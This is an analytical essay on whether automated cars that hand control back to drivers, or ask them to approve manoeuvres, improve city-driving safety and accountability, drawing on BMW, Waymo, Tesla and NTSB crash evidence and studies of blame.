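BMW plans to sell a car that uses a simple form of driver approval in the city. BMWBlog (2026) describes a BMW video in which a development car drives through Munich, steering, braking and accelerating by itself. When pedestrians cross, the car stops and waits until they clear the road. The driver then gently presses the accelerator to confirm that the car can move off. According to BMWBlog, the car could move off by itself, but BMW wants the driver's confirmation for safety reasons.

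BMW Group's own account, *Symbiotic Drive*, says the city assistant will help with turns, right-of-way situations, roundabouts and lane changes as long as it detects an attentive driver. The account doesn't mention the accelerator press, and it gives the end of 2026 for the German launch, while BMWBlog gives 2027. According to BMW Group, the driver can also steer or brake lightly without switching the assistance off, so the system combines driver approval with a little shared control.

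BMW's system is Level 2, and the driver must keep her hands on the wheel in the city. She is supposed to keep watching the pedestrians, whereas the driver in the Ulm design may have been watching a film. The accelerator press therefore avoids the slowest part of the Ulm exchange, but only because she is never allowed to look away. The Ulm driver also supplies information that the car lacks, while the BMW driver, if the car can handle the situation alone, is there to check its decision.

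The pedal has some advantages over a touchscreen. The driver can find it without looking, and pressing it already means "go" to anyone who drives. The car is stationary when she presses it, so she can take her time.

BMW also combines checking and approving in one action. On the motorway, the driver confirms an automated lane change by looking in the wing mirror, so she can't approve it without at least turning her eyes to where the danger would be. This would have been useful in the overtaking experiment.

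### Approving out of habit

A driver whose approvals almost always turn out well has little reason to keep checking. The last trial of the 2019 overtaking experiment shows how quickly this might happen. Participants had approved only 12 overtakes and some practice runs before the oncoming car appeared, and one of those who approved too early said afterwards that people click the button too thoughtlessly. Only six of the 27 drivers with usable eye-tracking data looked in the rear-view mirror before approving. But no comparison group met the oncoming car on its first trial, so the experiment can't show whether habit or the poor view caused the early approvals.

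Habit largely cancels the benefit of a second check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software would wrongly move off once in 10,000 times and an attentive driver would miss the same danger once in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both fail once in a million times. But if she presses the pedal without looking nine times out of ten, both fail about once in 11,000 times, hardly better than the software alone. Her accuracy when she does look barely affects this result. A press made without looking would still count as her approval when someone has to decide who was responsible.

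When the automation catches a driver's mistake, it may reinforce the habit of leaving the checking to the car. One participant reported trusting the automation substantially more after it cancelled their overtake. This trust in the car's ability to detect an oncoming vehicle is reasonable, but it could encourage the driver to check less.

Walch and colleagues recommend monitoring the driver's eyes and rejecting an approval if she probably hasn't checked the traffic. This would catch a driver who never looked up, but not one who looked towards the cyclists while thinking about something else.

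### When the situation changes after approval

A driver approves a manoeuvre based on the traffic at that moment, but the traffic can change before the manoeuvre is finished. Suppose the car has to travel 20 metres on the wrong side of the road to pass the van. At 10 km/h, this takes about seven seconds, during which a cyclist riding at 15 km/h covers 30 metres. One of the cyclists may swing out to avoid a pothole a second after the woman approves.

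If the driver were steering, she would creep forward and slow down again if the oncoming driver didn't wait. With a single click, she can't tell the car to go only while he's still waiting. If she has to hold a button instead, she can withdraw her approval by letting go, so holding is the better choice for the narrow street despite its lower usability score.

She would have to hold it for longer than the participants at Ulm did. On the rural road, the car needed the driver only for the two or three seconds it took to change lanes, after which its sensors could detect the oncoming traffic. On the narrow street, the car may detect everyone and still be unable to predict what they will do, so her judgement remains useful until the car is back on its own side.

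The automation must also be able to cancel the manoeuvre. It can detect a cyclist who has already moved into the car's path even if it couldn't predict that he would, and at 10 km/h the car can stop within a couple of metres. But if the car stops beside the van, it blocks the oncoming lane and may have to reverse to return to its own side. The designer therefore has to plan what the car will do if the driver or the software cancels at any point in the manoeuvre.

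### Seeing only what the display shows

A driver who looks up from a book may look at the screen before she looks at the street. If the car has missed a cyclist, the screen doesn't show him, and she may approve a manoeuvre that endangers him. Her decision is then not an independent check on the car's, because both depend on the same sensors.

Advice on the display can have a similar effect. In *Strong Together*, the screen coloured large gaps in the oncoming traffic green, medium ones orange and small ones red. This makes choosing easy, but a driver who simply picks green is repeating the software's assessment. The colours help if she is worse than the car at judging gaps, but much less if she is being asked because she is better at judging whether an oncoming driver will slow down.

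A spoken prompt and a control that the driver can operate by feel could give her less reason to look at the screen. But she still has to compare the screen with the street to check whether the car has detected both cyclists. If the car were stationary, the software could wait until she had looked at both the screen and the street before accepting her approval. In a moving car, each glance at the screen takes time away from watching the people she is supposed to judge.

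## Whether returning control makes city driving safer

A driver who takes over late or approves a manoeuvre without looking can cause a crash that the automation would have avoided. She can also prevent a crash that it would have caused. The claim that returning control makes city driving safer overall rests on four premises:

1. In routine driving, automation is at least as safe as a person.
2. In coordination-difficult situations, a person is safer than automation.
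3. The person is ready to drive when the car calls.
4. Switching between the two doesn't cost more safety than it gains.

### Adding up the risk

The premises fit into one formula. For a car that returns control, the number of crashes per million kilometres is

R = (1 − *q*)*a* + *q*[*r*·*h* + (1 − *r*)*u*] + *s*

Here *q* is the share of driving that is hard, and *a* is the automation's crash rate in the rest. When the car signals the driver to take over, she is ready with probability *r*. Her crash rate in hard driving is *h* if she is ready and *u* if she isn't. The last term, *s*, covers the crashes that switching control causes.

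Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of city driving is hard. In routine driving, the automation has 0.5 crashes per million kilometres and a human has 1. In hard driving, a ready human has 10, an unready one has 30, and the automation has 20 if it carries on alone. If the driver is ready nine times out of ten and switching costs nothing,

R = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30) = 1.075

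A human who drives the whole way has 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes, and automation alone has 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.475. With these numbers, returning control prevents about a quarter of the crashes either would have alone. The table shows the effect of changing one number.

| Change | Returning control | Automation alone | Human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.075 | 1.475 | 1.45 |
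| The driver is ready only half the time | 1.475 | 1.475 | 1.45 |
| The automation's rate in hard driving falls to 10 | 1.075 | 0.975 | 1.45 |
| The car recognises only 60 per cent of hard situations | 1.235 | 1.475 | 1.45 |
| Switching adds 0.4 crashes | 1.475 | 1.475 | 1.45 |

If *m* is the automation's own crash rate in hard driving and switching is free, returning control beats automation alone only when

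*r* > (*u* − *m*) / (*u* − *h*)

The driver has to be ready more than half the time when *m* is 20, and more than nine times out of ten when *m* is 12. When *m* is 10, returning control is no safer even if she is always ready. So the better the software gets, the more reliable the driver has to be. But better software also calls on her less often, which is likely to make her less reliable. I think this is the most serious difficulty for the safety argument, and the formula leaves it out because it treats *m* and *r* as independent.

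A designer can also reduce the harm an unready driver does. If the car stops before the handover and an unready driver usually does nothing, *u* might fall from 30 to 12. A driver who is ready only half the time then gives a total of 1.025, slightly better than the total for a moving car with a driver who is ready nine times out of ten. Any rear-end crashes caused by the stopping would count towards *s*.

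### Routine driving

Whether automation is safer than a person in routine driving depends on the system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

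Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has a very different record. It has carried members of the public in driverless cars since 2020. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares these cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. All three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, not for Waymo, although the study relies on Waymo's mileage figures.

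Crash records for automated cars and human drivers are hard to compare fairly because, until 2025, American rules required companies to report even a car that scraped its underside entering a car park, whereas people fail to report about half of their crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that 22 per cent met that standard, and 64 of those crashes involved driverless Waymos.

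Driverless cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent. Interpreting the crash reports also required judgement, which adds some uncertainty. Many people don't report crashes that a reasonable person would, so the true human rate is probably higher.

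Most city driving is routine, so a fleet that drove badly in routine conditions could hardly achieve an overall rate this low. The result is also better than some researchers at the same institute once expected. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* estimated that seeing better than people and never being incapacitated would prevent only about a third of crashes, and that designers would have to program the cars to put safety first to avoid the rest. A reduction of two-thirds suggests that Waymo's cars benefit from cautious driving as well as good sensors.

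This doesn't mean that the woman's car is equally safe on the wide avenue. Waymo built its system to work without a driver. A manufacturer that relies on the driver for hard situations may use cheaper sensors and simpler software, and the car would depend on them in easy situations too.

### Hard situations

Driverless services cast the most doubt on the premise that people are safer in hard situations. Waymo's own researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covering 7.1 million miles in 2024 and extended it to 56.7 million in 2025. According to Waymo's summary of the larger study, its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 96 per cent fewer at intersections.

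Waymo has since applied much the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. The table compares the number of crashes with a reported injury to the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The newer figures come from the company's website, not from a journal.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
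| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The human figures come from police records of passenger-car crashes on streets other than freeways. Waymo's researchers adjusted them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and added an allowance for unreported injury crashes. Other researchers can check the crash counts, because the company publishes the identification numbers of the federal reports.

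Some of the largest reductions are in crashes at intersections and those involving pedestrians and cyclists, where one would expect a lack of human judgement to show. The smallest is in rear-end crashes, which Nyholm and Smids attributed to incompatible driving styles. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into the back of them 40 per cent less often. Waymo's cars therefore seem less prone to rear-end crashes than ordinary cars, even if other people still find them harder to predict than they should.

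In the IIHS study, the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. If dense streets cause the difference, the advantage is smaller in the kind of traffic the proposal covers. But Waymo's own study found a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, larger than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. The two studies count different crashes over different years, and Waymo's adjustment raises the human benchmark where its cars drive disproportionately on dangerous streets. I would put more weight on the reduction that both studies found than on either ranking of the cities.

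Automated cars may be worse than human drivers at turning. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* paired crashes that happened in similar circumstances. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), automated cars did better in most circumstances but worse at dawn and dusk and while turning. The comparison doesn't include mileage, so it can't give a crash rate. Turning left across oncoming traffic usually requires coordination, but turning right into an empty street doesn't, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* treats turns across another vehicle's path separately.

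None of these studies has a category for situations where coordination is difficult. An incident involving a delivery van on a narrow street could appear under several crash types, or under none if nobody gets hurt. The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whereas the safety argument concerns a driver who is ready to take control. Even so, to match Waymo's record at intersections, such a driver would need to have about one twenty-seventh as many injury crashes as the average driver. That seems unlikely for intersections as a whole, though a ready driver might still do better than Waymo in a small subset of them.

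Crash records also leave out delay. A driverless car that waits ten minutes behind the van adds no crash to the record, however long it holds up its passengers. If the car handles hard situations mainly by waiting, calling a human saves time rather than preventing crashes. It could also cause some, because she takes the risk of pulling out when the automation would have kept waiting. Returning control may still be worth doing to save time, but the 2023 restatement claims that it improves safety.

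Waymo's remote staff can assist its cars with advice or decisions but don't steer them, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars keep to streets mapped in advance. The results therefore apply to one company's whole operation, and other companies' cars may do worse. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for those companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

Deaths are too rare to draw firm conclusions from yet. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2025. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. A fleet with the average death rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of no deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would be only moderate evidence that a fleet is safer than average.

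### Readiness

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why people are often badly placed to take over from a machine. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the remaining tasks. These are often the hardest ones, and the operators now get less practice for them.

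Bainbridge also drew on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. People can't do this effectively for much more than half an hour, even when they are motivated. Supervising automation therefore becomes harder as it improves, because problems become rarer. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

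Skills fade for a similar reason. A driver who covers 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that returns control for 5 per cent of the distance drives only 500 kilometres herself. She gets some practice at hard situations, which is more than Bainbridge's operators got, but little of the ordinary driving in which people learn how their car brakes and how local drivers behave. In the formula, her *h* slowly rises. Bainbridge suggested having operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, and a driver could likewise drive one trip a week manually, though this would help only if she kept to it.

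Drivers can also fail to take over while they are paying attention. In a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised a highly reliable but imperfect automated car on a test track for half an hour. The researchers explained the car's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, a stationary car or a large bag lay in the way, and the automation did not respond. Twenty-one people, or 28 per cent, crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. By most measures these drivers were ready, so a designer who estimates *r* from where drivers look will overestimate it.

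Drivers who are allowed to look away do even worse when the car doesn't alert them. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a test-track study with 49 people. They believed the car was driving itself, so they could read or answer emails, but a safety driver behind a partition was steering it with a joystick. When he let the car drift slowly into the oncoming lane without a warning, nobody took over safely in time. Six took over slightly late, and 40 took over too late or not at all.

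With a clear request, the same people did much better, though they still needed 5.1 seconds on average to get ready. In a simulator study with 72 people, which UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* summarises from an unpublished draft, the probability of a collision was 6 per cent with a timely warning and up to 52 per cent without one. But heavy traffic often outweighed the benefit of the warning, which is a problem for a design that returns control to the driver because the traffic is difficult.

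Some people do stay alert while the car drives. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues drove eight Dutch driving assessors through real traffic jams in a car that seemed to be automated. The assessors kept checking mirrors and neighbouring lanes even though a Level 3 car would have let them look away. But they train driving examiners for a living, and the researchers had told them that monitoring was their main task. If ordinary drivers had to do the same, the car would not really be operating at Level 3.

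### Watching the driver

A driver monitoring system is meant to keep the driver ready to take over, usually with a camera that tracks her head and eyes. If she looks away from the road for too long, it alerts her. A car can also use the system before a handover, for instance to give a distracted driver more warning or to stop if she has fallen asleep.

Two American crashes show how such a system can miss a distracted driver. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) is a report on them by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates serious transport accidents. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary cars on motorways at night at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

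The driver in San Antonio kept looking at the car's central screen. Ford's system timed each look away from the road, but even a brief glance back reset the timer, so a driver could look elsewhere most of the time without an alert. The board wants systems to evaluate glances over a longer period. In Philadelphia, the system couldn't distinguish whether the driver was looking at the road or at something between her and the road, so she could hold a phone in her line of sight.

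The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash partly on automation, but also on the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and on a speed about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The crashes are weak evidence about narrow streets, where cars are slower. But in both cases the vehicle directly ahead had swerved around the stationary cars moments earlier, which suggests that an attentive driver had a chance to avoid them.

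Better monitoring is possible. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reported that GM's Super Cruise and one of Nissan's systems received only "marginal" ratings when IIHS first rated the safeguards on partial automation that year. The NTSB now cites testing by IIHS and its European counterpart as stricter than anything American regulators require. But stricter monitoring of where drivers look wouldn't have helped the people who crashed in the experiment by Victor and colleagues.

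Monitoring also can't help if the car doesn't detect that it needs a human. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car-safety regulator, identifies nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that drivers can use in cities. The crashes, one of them fatal, happened in conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system didn't detect that its cameras could no longer see properly, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's later software update might have affected three of the nine. The regulator extended the investigation in March 2026 and hasn't established a defect. Glare is a perception problem, but software that overestimates how well it sees may also overestimate how well it can predict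 what a cyclist will do.

### What each switch costs

A handover is itself a risk, even if the driver is awake and willing. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite research on real roads in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to start watching the road as they would in normal manual driving. At 30 km/h, the car covers 125 metres in 15 seconds. By then, the woman may have already passed the van and switched the automation back on.

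Unnecessary calls add to *s* without preventing any crashes. In the earlier example, where the forecast catches 90 per cent of hard encounters, the driver got about 12 calls per trip, ten of them unnecessary. With 10-kilometre trips, that makes 1.2 million calls per million kilometres. Suppose one call in 10 million leads to a crash that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Then *s* is 0.12, and returning control keeps most of its advantage. If the rate is one in 3 million, which nobody could distinguish from one in 10 million in a simulator, *s* is 0.4 and the whole advantage over automation alone is gone.

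But false alarms also have a benefit, because drivers who get frequent requests stay readier to take over than those who almost never get one. In the DEKRA study, participants spent about 35 per cent of their time watching the traffic and the controls before any request, and about 44 per cent after one, whether or not the request had an obvious reason. The share rose to 54 per cent after the car drifted out of its lane. Drivers who get frequent requests also get less reading done, and they may eventually stop using the automation.

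### Crash records of supervised cars

Laboratory estimates of *r*, *h* and *s* matter less if crash data are available for the finished cars. Few Level 3 cars are on the road, so most of the evidence concerns Level 2.

Insurers' researchers have found little benefit from partial automation, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and that BMWs and Minis with these features had 13 per cent fewer. Adding partial automation brought no measurable further reduction in either case.

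Insurance claims don't record the type of road, so minor collisions in town might have hidden a benefit on motorways. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore used police reports from 17 states to examine motorways and slower roads separately. Cars with the Nissan system initially appeared safer, running into the vehicle ahead 62 per cent less often than cars without any such technology. The reduction was 54 per cent for cars with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead.

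But the advantage was just as large on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where the lane-centring often doesn't work and few drivers would switch it on. It was greatest in the dark. Cicchino found that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights, which could explain some of the difference. For the BMWs, she found no significant benefit on either kind of road. She couldn't tell whether a driver had the system switched on. The cars were also at least five years old, so newer systems may do better.

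The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger. Axios reports that a 2026 study by the insurers' data institute again found 13 per cent fewer property damage claims among cars with it. Emergency braking reverses the roles in the proposal, because the human drives and the automation steps in when she fails. It doesn't depend on keeping a person vigilant, because the automation does the monitoring and boredom doesn't affect it.

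Tesla's figures are much more favorable, and they are closer to the proposal because they include city streets. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reproduces the company's count for non-highway roads. Teslas using supervised FSD drove about 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with about 0.7 million for American cars in general. If these figures were comparable, automation with a human supervisor would be about seven times safer than ordinary driving.

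Tesla's crash figures aren't comparable with the American average, which includes old cars without emergency braking. Manually driven Teslas with the same safety features would be a better benchmark. Early users may also choose easier roads or pay more attention than most drivers. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, Tesla sometimes receives no data after a crash, reportedly including several fatal ones, so its count may omit some of the worst crashes.

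Drivers also decide when to switch the automation on. In the simulator study *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025), 29 people used adaptive cruise control for less of the time as traffic and roadworks increased. If Tesla owners do the same, they drive the hard miles themselves, and the automation's crash rate looks good even if it adds no safety. The proposal also recommends that humans drive in complex traffic, so a fair test has to count crashes over the whole journey, including those after the driver takes over.

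News reports from China suggest that drivers there also have trouble supervising automation. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers 4,669 crashes involving cars with low-level automation. Distraction featured in 28.7 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent of crashes involving other motor vehicles. Because the data come from news reports, some of the difference may reflect what journalists ask about when a car has driver assistance.

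### The same streets

A direct test would compare human driving, automation alone and automation that returns control on the same city streets. The closest example here is a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). They compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, supervised automated cars, and driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise. But the supervisors in such test cars are trained staff whose job is to watch the road, unlike a commuter who may be reading when she has to take over.

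An insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars overall. Compared with only the latest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the newer technology narrowed the gap only slightly. However, those cars assisted their drivers rather than driving themselves and returning control, and the comparison doesn't isolate the situations in which a self-driving car would return control.

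Some of the missing evidence may already exist. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS considered serious enough to report to the police, 25 happened while a human was supervising. But companies don't have to publish how many miles they drive under supervision, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the supervised crash rate and compare it with the driverless rate.

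## Whether returning control makes a person answerable

The other benefit that Mecacci and his colleagues claim for returning control is better accountability, which doesn't depend on crash rates. Even if a driver hit as many cyclists on the narrow street as the automation would, the victims' families might prefer a design that lets them ask a person why it happened.

A person is answerable for harm if others can rightly ask them to explain and justify it. Being answerable is different from being to blame. A driver who breaks a shop window while swerving to avoid a child has to explain herself, but few people would blame her once she has. Being answerable is also different from having to pay, since an insurer pays for damage without having done anything wrong.

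The argument for the cooperative design goes like this:

1. A person can answer for harm done by a machine that she controlled.
2. A car that returns operational control to its driver puts her in control.
3. So when the car returns control in a hard situation, someone can answer for what happens.

"Control" has two meanings in the argument that returning control makes a person answerable. A person can answer for a machine if she has effective control, meaning that she understands what is happening and can change it in time. A handover guarantees only nominal control, in which the automation has stopped steering and the person is officially driving, even if she is still looking at her book.

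Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, found this mismatch in three crashes. A Tesla drove into a lorry's trailer in Florida in 2016, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and another Tesla hit a parked police car in California two months later. Each company required the person at the wheel to watch the road and step in, but apparently none of the three did so in time. Formally, somebody was always in charge, because a car can return control whether or not the driver is ready. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, describe such responsibility as nominal. They cite research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over.

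### Did she have a fair opportunity?

Mecacci and his colleagues accept that road users are less to blame for failing to meet an obligation if they had no fair opportunity to meet it. A driver has a fair opportunity when she knows that she has to act, has good enough information to decide how, and has the time and means to do it. Four versions of the same crash show how often returning control gives the driver that opportunity.

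Suppose the woman is reading while her Level 3 car drives at 30 km/h. A chime and a voice tell her to take over within twelve seconds. She hears them, finishes her page, and the car hits a cyclist. Twelve seconds is too short for the slowest drivers, but she didn't try, so she can be held answerable for ignoring the request. This case suits the argument best, but even here her fault doesn't clear the manufacturer. The car could easily have stopped within twelve seconds, but someone decided it should keep going, and the cyclist's family can fairly ask that person why.

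Now suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and alerts her two seconds before it reaches the cyclist. That is less than the average takeover time, so she has operational control but no fair opportunity to use it. Even if she reacts unusually fast and swerves the wrong way, she will have had no time to look before steering.

At Level 2, the same two seconds are harder to judge, because the driver could have responded as soon as the cyclist came into view, before the car alerted her. She can be held answerable for not looking if she had been driving for five minutes, but her lapse is easier to excuse after an hour of supervising an almost faultless system, because few people stay vigilant that long.

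A system that asks the driver to make a decision can give her plenty of time and still mislead her. Suppose the car has stopped behind a delivery van, and the screen shows one cyclist and a clear path. The driver approves the manoeuvre, and the car hits a second cyclist who never appeared on the screen. If he was visible through the windscreen, she can be held answerable for not looking up. If a parked lorry hid him, she made the decision but had no way of knowing it was dangerous. In that case, the people who designed and tested the display have more to answer for than she does.

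She also needs to know how the machine behaves. Calvert and colleagues cite the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which 346 people died. The pilots had their hands on the controls, but they didn't know that Boeing had installed a new automatic system. Car buyers may not be much better informed. Eleven Dutch driving examiners told Daniël Heikoop and colleagues in a focus group that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure drivers understand their cars' assistance features.

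In the last version, the car gives no alert because its software has predicted with high confidence that the cyclist will wait. A Level 3 driver who is reading has done nothing wrong, and the argument doesn't apply to her because the car never returned control. The accountability claim therefore doesn't cover any crash in which the automation fails to detect that a human should take over.

The Arizona crash was close to this. Uber's system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision, and 1.3 seconds before it, determined that the car had to brake. But Uber had disabled emergency braking while the system was driving, and had not designed the car to alert the operator. She was distracted and reacted less than a second before impact. She can answer for looking away, since her job was to watch the road, but Uber can also answer for not warning her during those six seconds, when a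 warning might have helped.

### Blame as a crumple zone

One way to make sure somebody is answerable is to give everyone who uses an automated car a duty to watch the road and intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, find this legitimate only if the user has an actual chance to prevent the accident. Otherwise, they argue, publicly saying that the user killed someone through inattention is a form of defamation. This rules out blaming a driver who gets two seconds to take over, but not one who pulls out carelessly after the car has stopped and given her time to look.

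Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also discuss a scheme in which users have no duty to intervene and no criminal responsibility, but bear the financial cost of accidents. If such a scheme works, it can compensate victims without treating a passenger as the driver. The need for compensation would then not justify returning control, and the case for doing so would have to rest on the value of an explanation or of justified blame.

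The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the unfair kind of blame after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology (Elish 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France 447, whose dependence on computers puzzled Mindell. An abstract of one of her talks (University of Miami School of Law, *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*) contrasts the promise that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the automation with the more complicated way people and robots share control in practice.

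This is a serious objection to the cooperative design, because the design makes the driver the last person to touch the controls before many of the worst crashes. Anyone reconstructing such a crash will find a takeover request, the time it was issued, and a driver who did the wrong thing. Still, not every driver blamed for a crash involving automation is a scapegoat. Elish's concept covers people who had little control, but the woman who finished her page had control for twelve seconds.

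Manufacturers can make the problem worse through the terms they set. Tesla's manual told owners to drive attentively at all times and be ready to act immediately. Calvert and colleagues report that many companies, though not all, have used such disclaimers to shield themselves from legal and moral consequences. A manufacturer could reply, with some justification, that the driver agreed to the terms and didn't have to switch the automation on. A man who drives knowing he is exhausted can be answerable for a crash he causes while asleep, because he had a fair opportunity to avoid it when he decided to drive. Likewise, a driver who has learned that she can't keep watching can be answerable for continuing to use the system.

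That reply works only if she knew what she was taking on. Advertising that exaggerates what the car can do takes away some of that knowledge, and agreeing to watch the road for two hours doesn't make her able to do it. Nyholm and Smids ask whether most operators could do what the design requires, which is a good test for the small print too. Manufacturers whose cars have driver-facing cameras could answer that question. If their own recordings show that most drivers look away after twenty minutes, they can't honestly say they expected drivers to keep watching.

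### Whom people blame in experiments

After the 2016 Florida crash, a rumour spread that the dead driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked whether this focus on the driver was peculiar to the news coverage or whether people generally blame the human when a human and a machine have both failed.

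In three online experiments, Americans read short descriptions of a car killing a pedestrian. In most of the cars, one party drove and the other was supposed to monitor the driving and correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each party was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. The researchers combined the two ratings because they hardly differed.

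In one kind of story, the car was on a safe course until the monitor intervened and steered it into a pedestrian. People blamed whoever had made the mistake. In the first two experiments, when a human and a machine shared control of the car, the one that intervened received average blame scores between 78 and 87 and the other between 16 and 24, whether the human or the machine had intervened.

In the other kind, the driver headed straight for a pedestrian and the monitor did nothing. The table gives the average ratings from the 779-participant experiment that also included cars with a single driver.

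| Who was driving | Human's rating | Rating of the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human, with a machine monitoring | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine, with a human monitoring | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

When both failed, people blamed the machine less than the human, whichever of them was driving. In another experiment, with 786 participants, the machine scored 57.2 when it drove with a human monitor but about 68 when the monitor was another machine, although it did the same thing in both stories. People rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the difference.

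The last two rows of the table matter most for the cooperative design. Giving the human a monitoring job raised her rating by about 38 points and lowered the machine's by 16. The design gives people someone to blame, but it also takes some pressure off the manufacturer. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would react the same way and leave carmakers with too little reason to improve their cars.

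The blame may have been fair, because the stories gave the human the job of correcting the machine. Participants who assumed that the human could have done so had good reason to blame her. Her role was closer to a supervisor's than to that of a driver who has just received a takeover request. The pattern also disappeared in the third experiment, in which 973 people read about cars that had to hit either one pedestrian or five. There, human and machine received similar ratings, mostly around 40 or a little below. The participants answered in 2017, so few of them had probably had much experience of automated cars.

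Later studies bear more directly on whether blaming the human is fair. Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) found that drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, summarise two studies by Zhai and colleagues. People held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. But they still assigned some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee that harm might occur.

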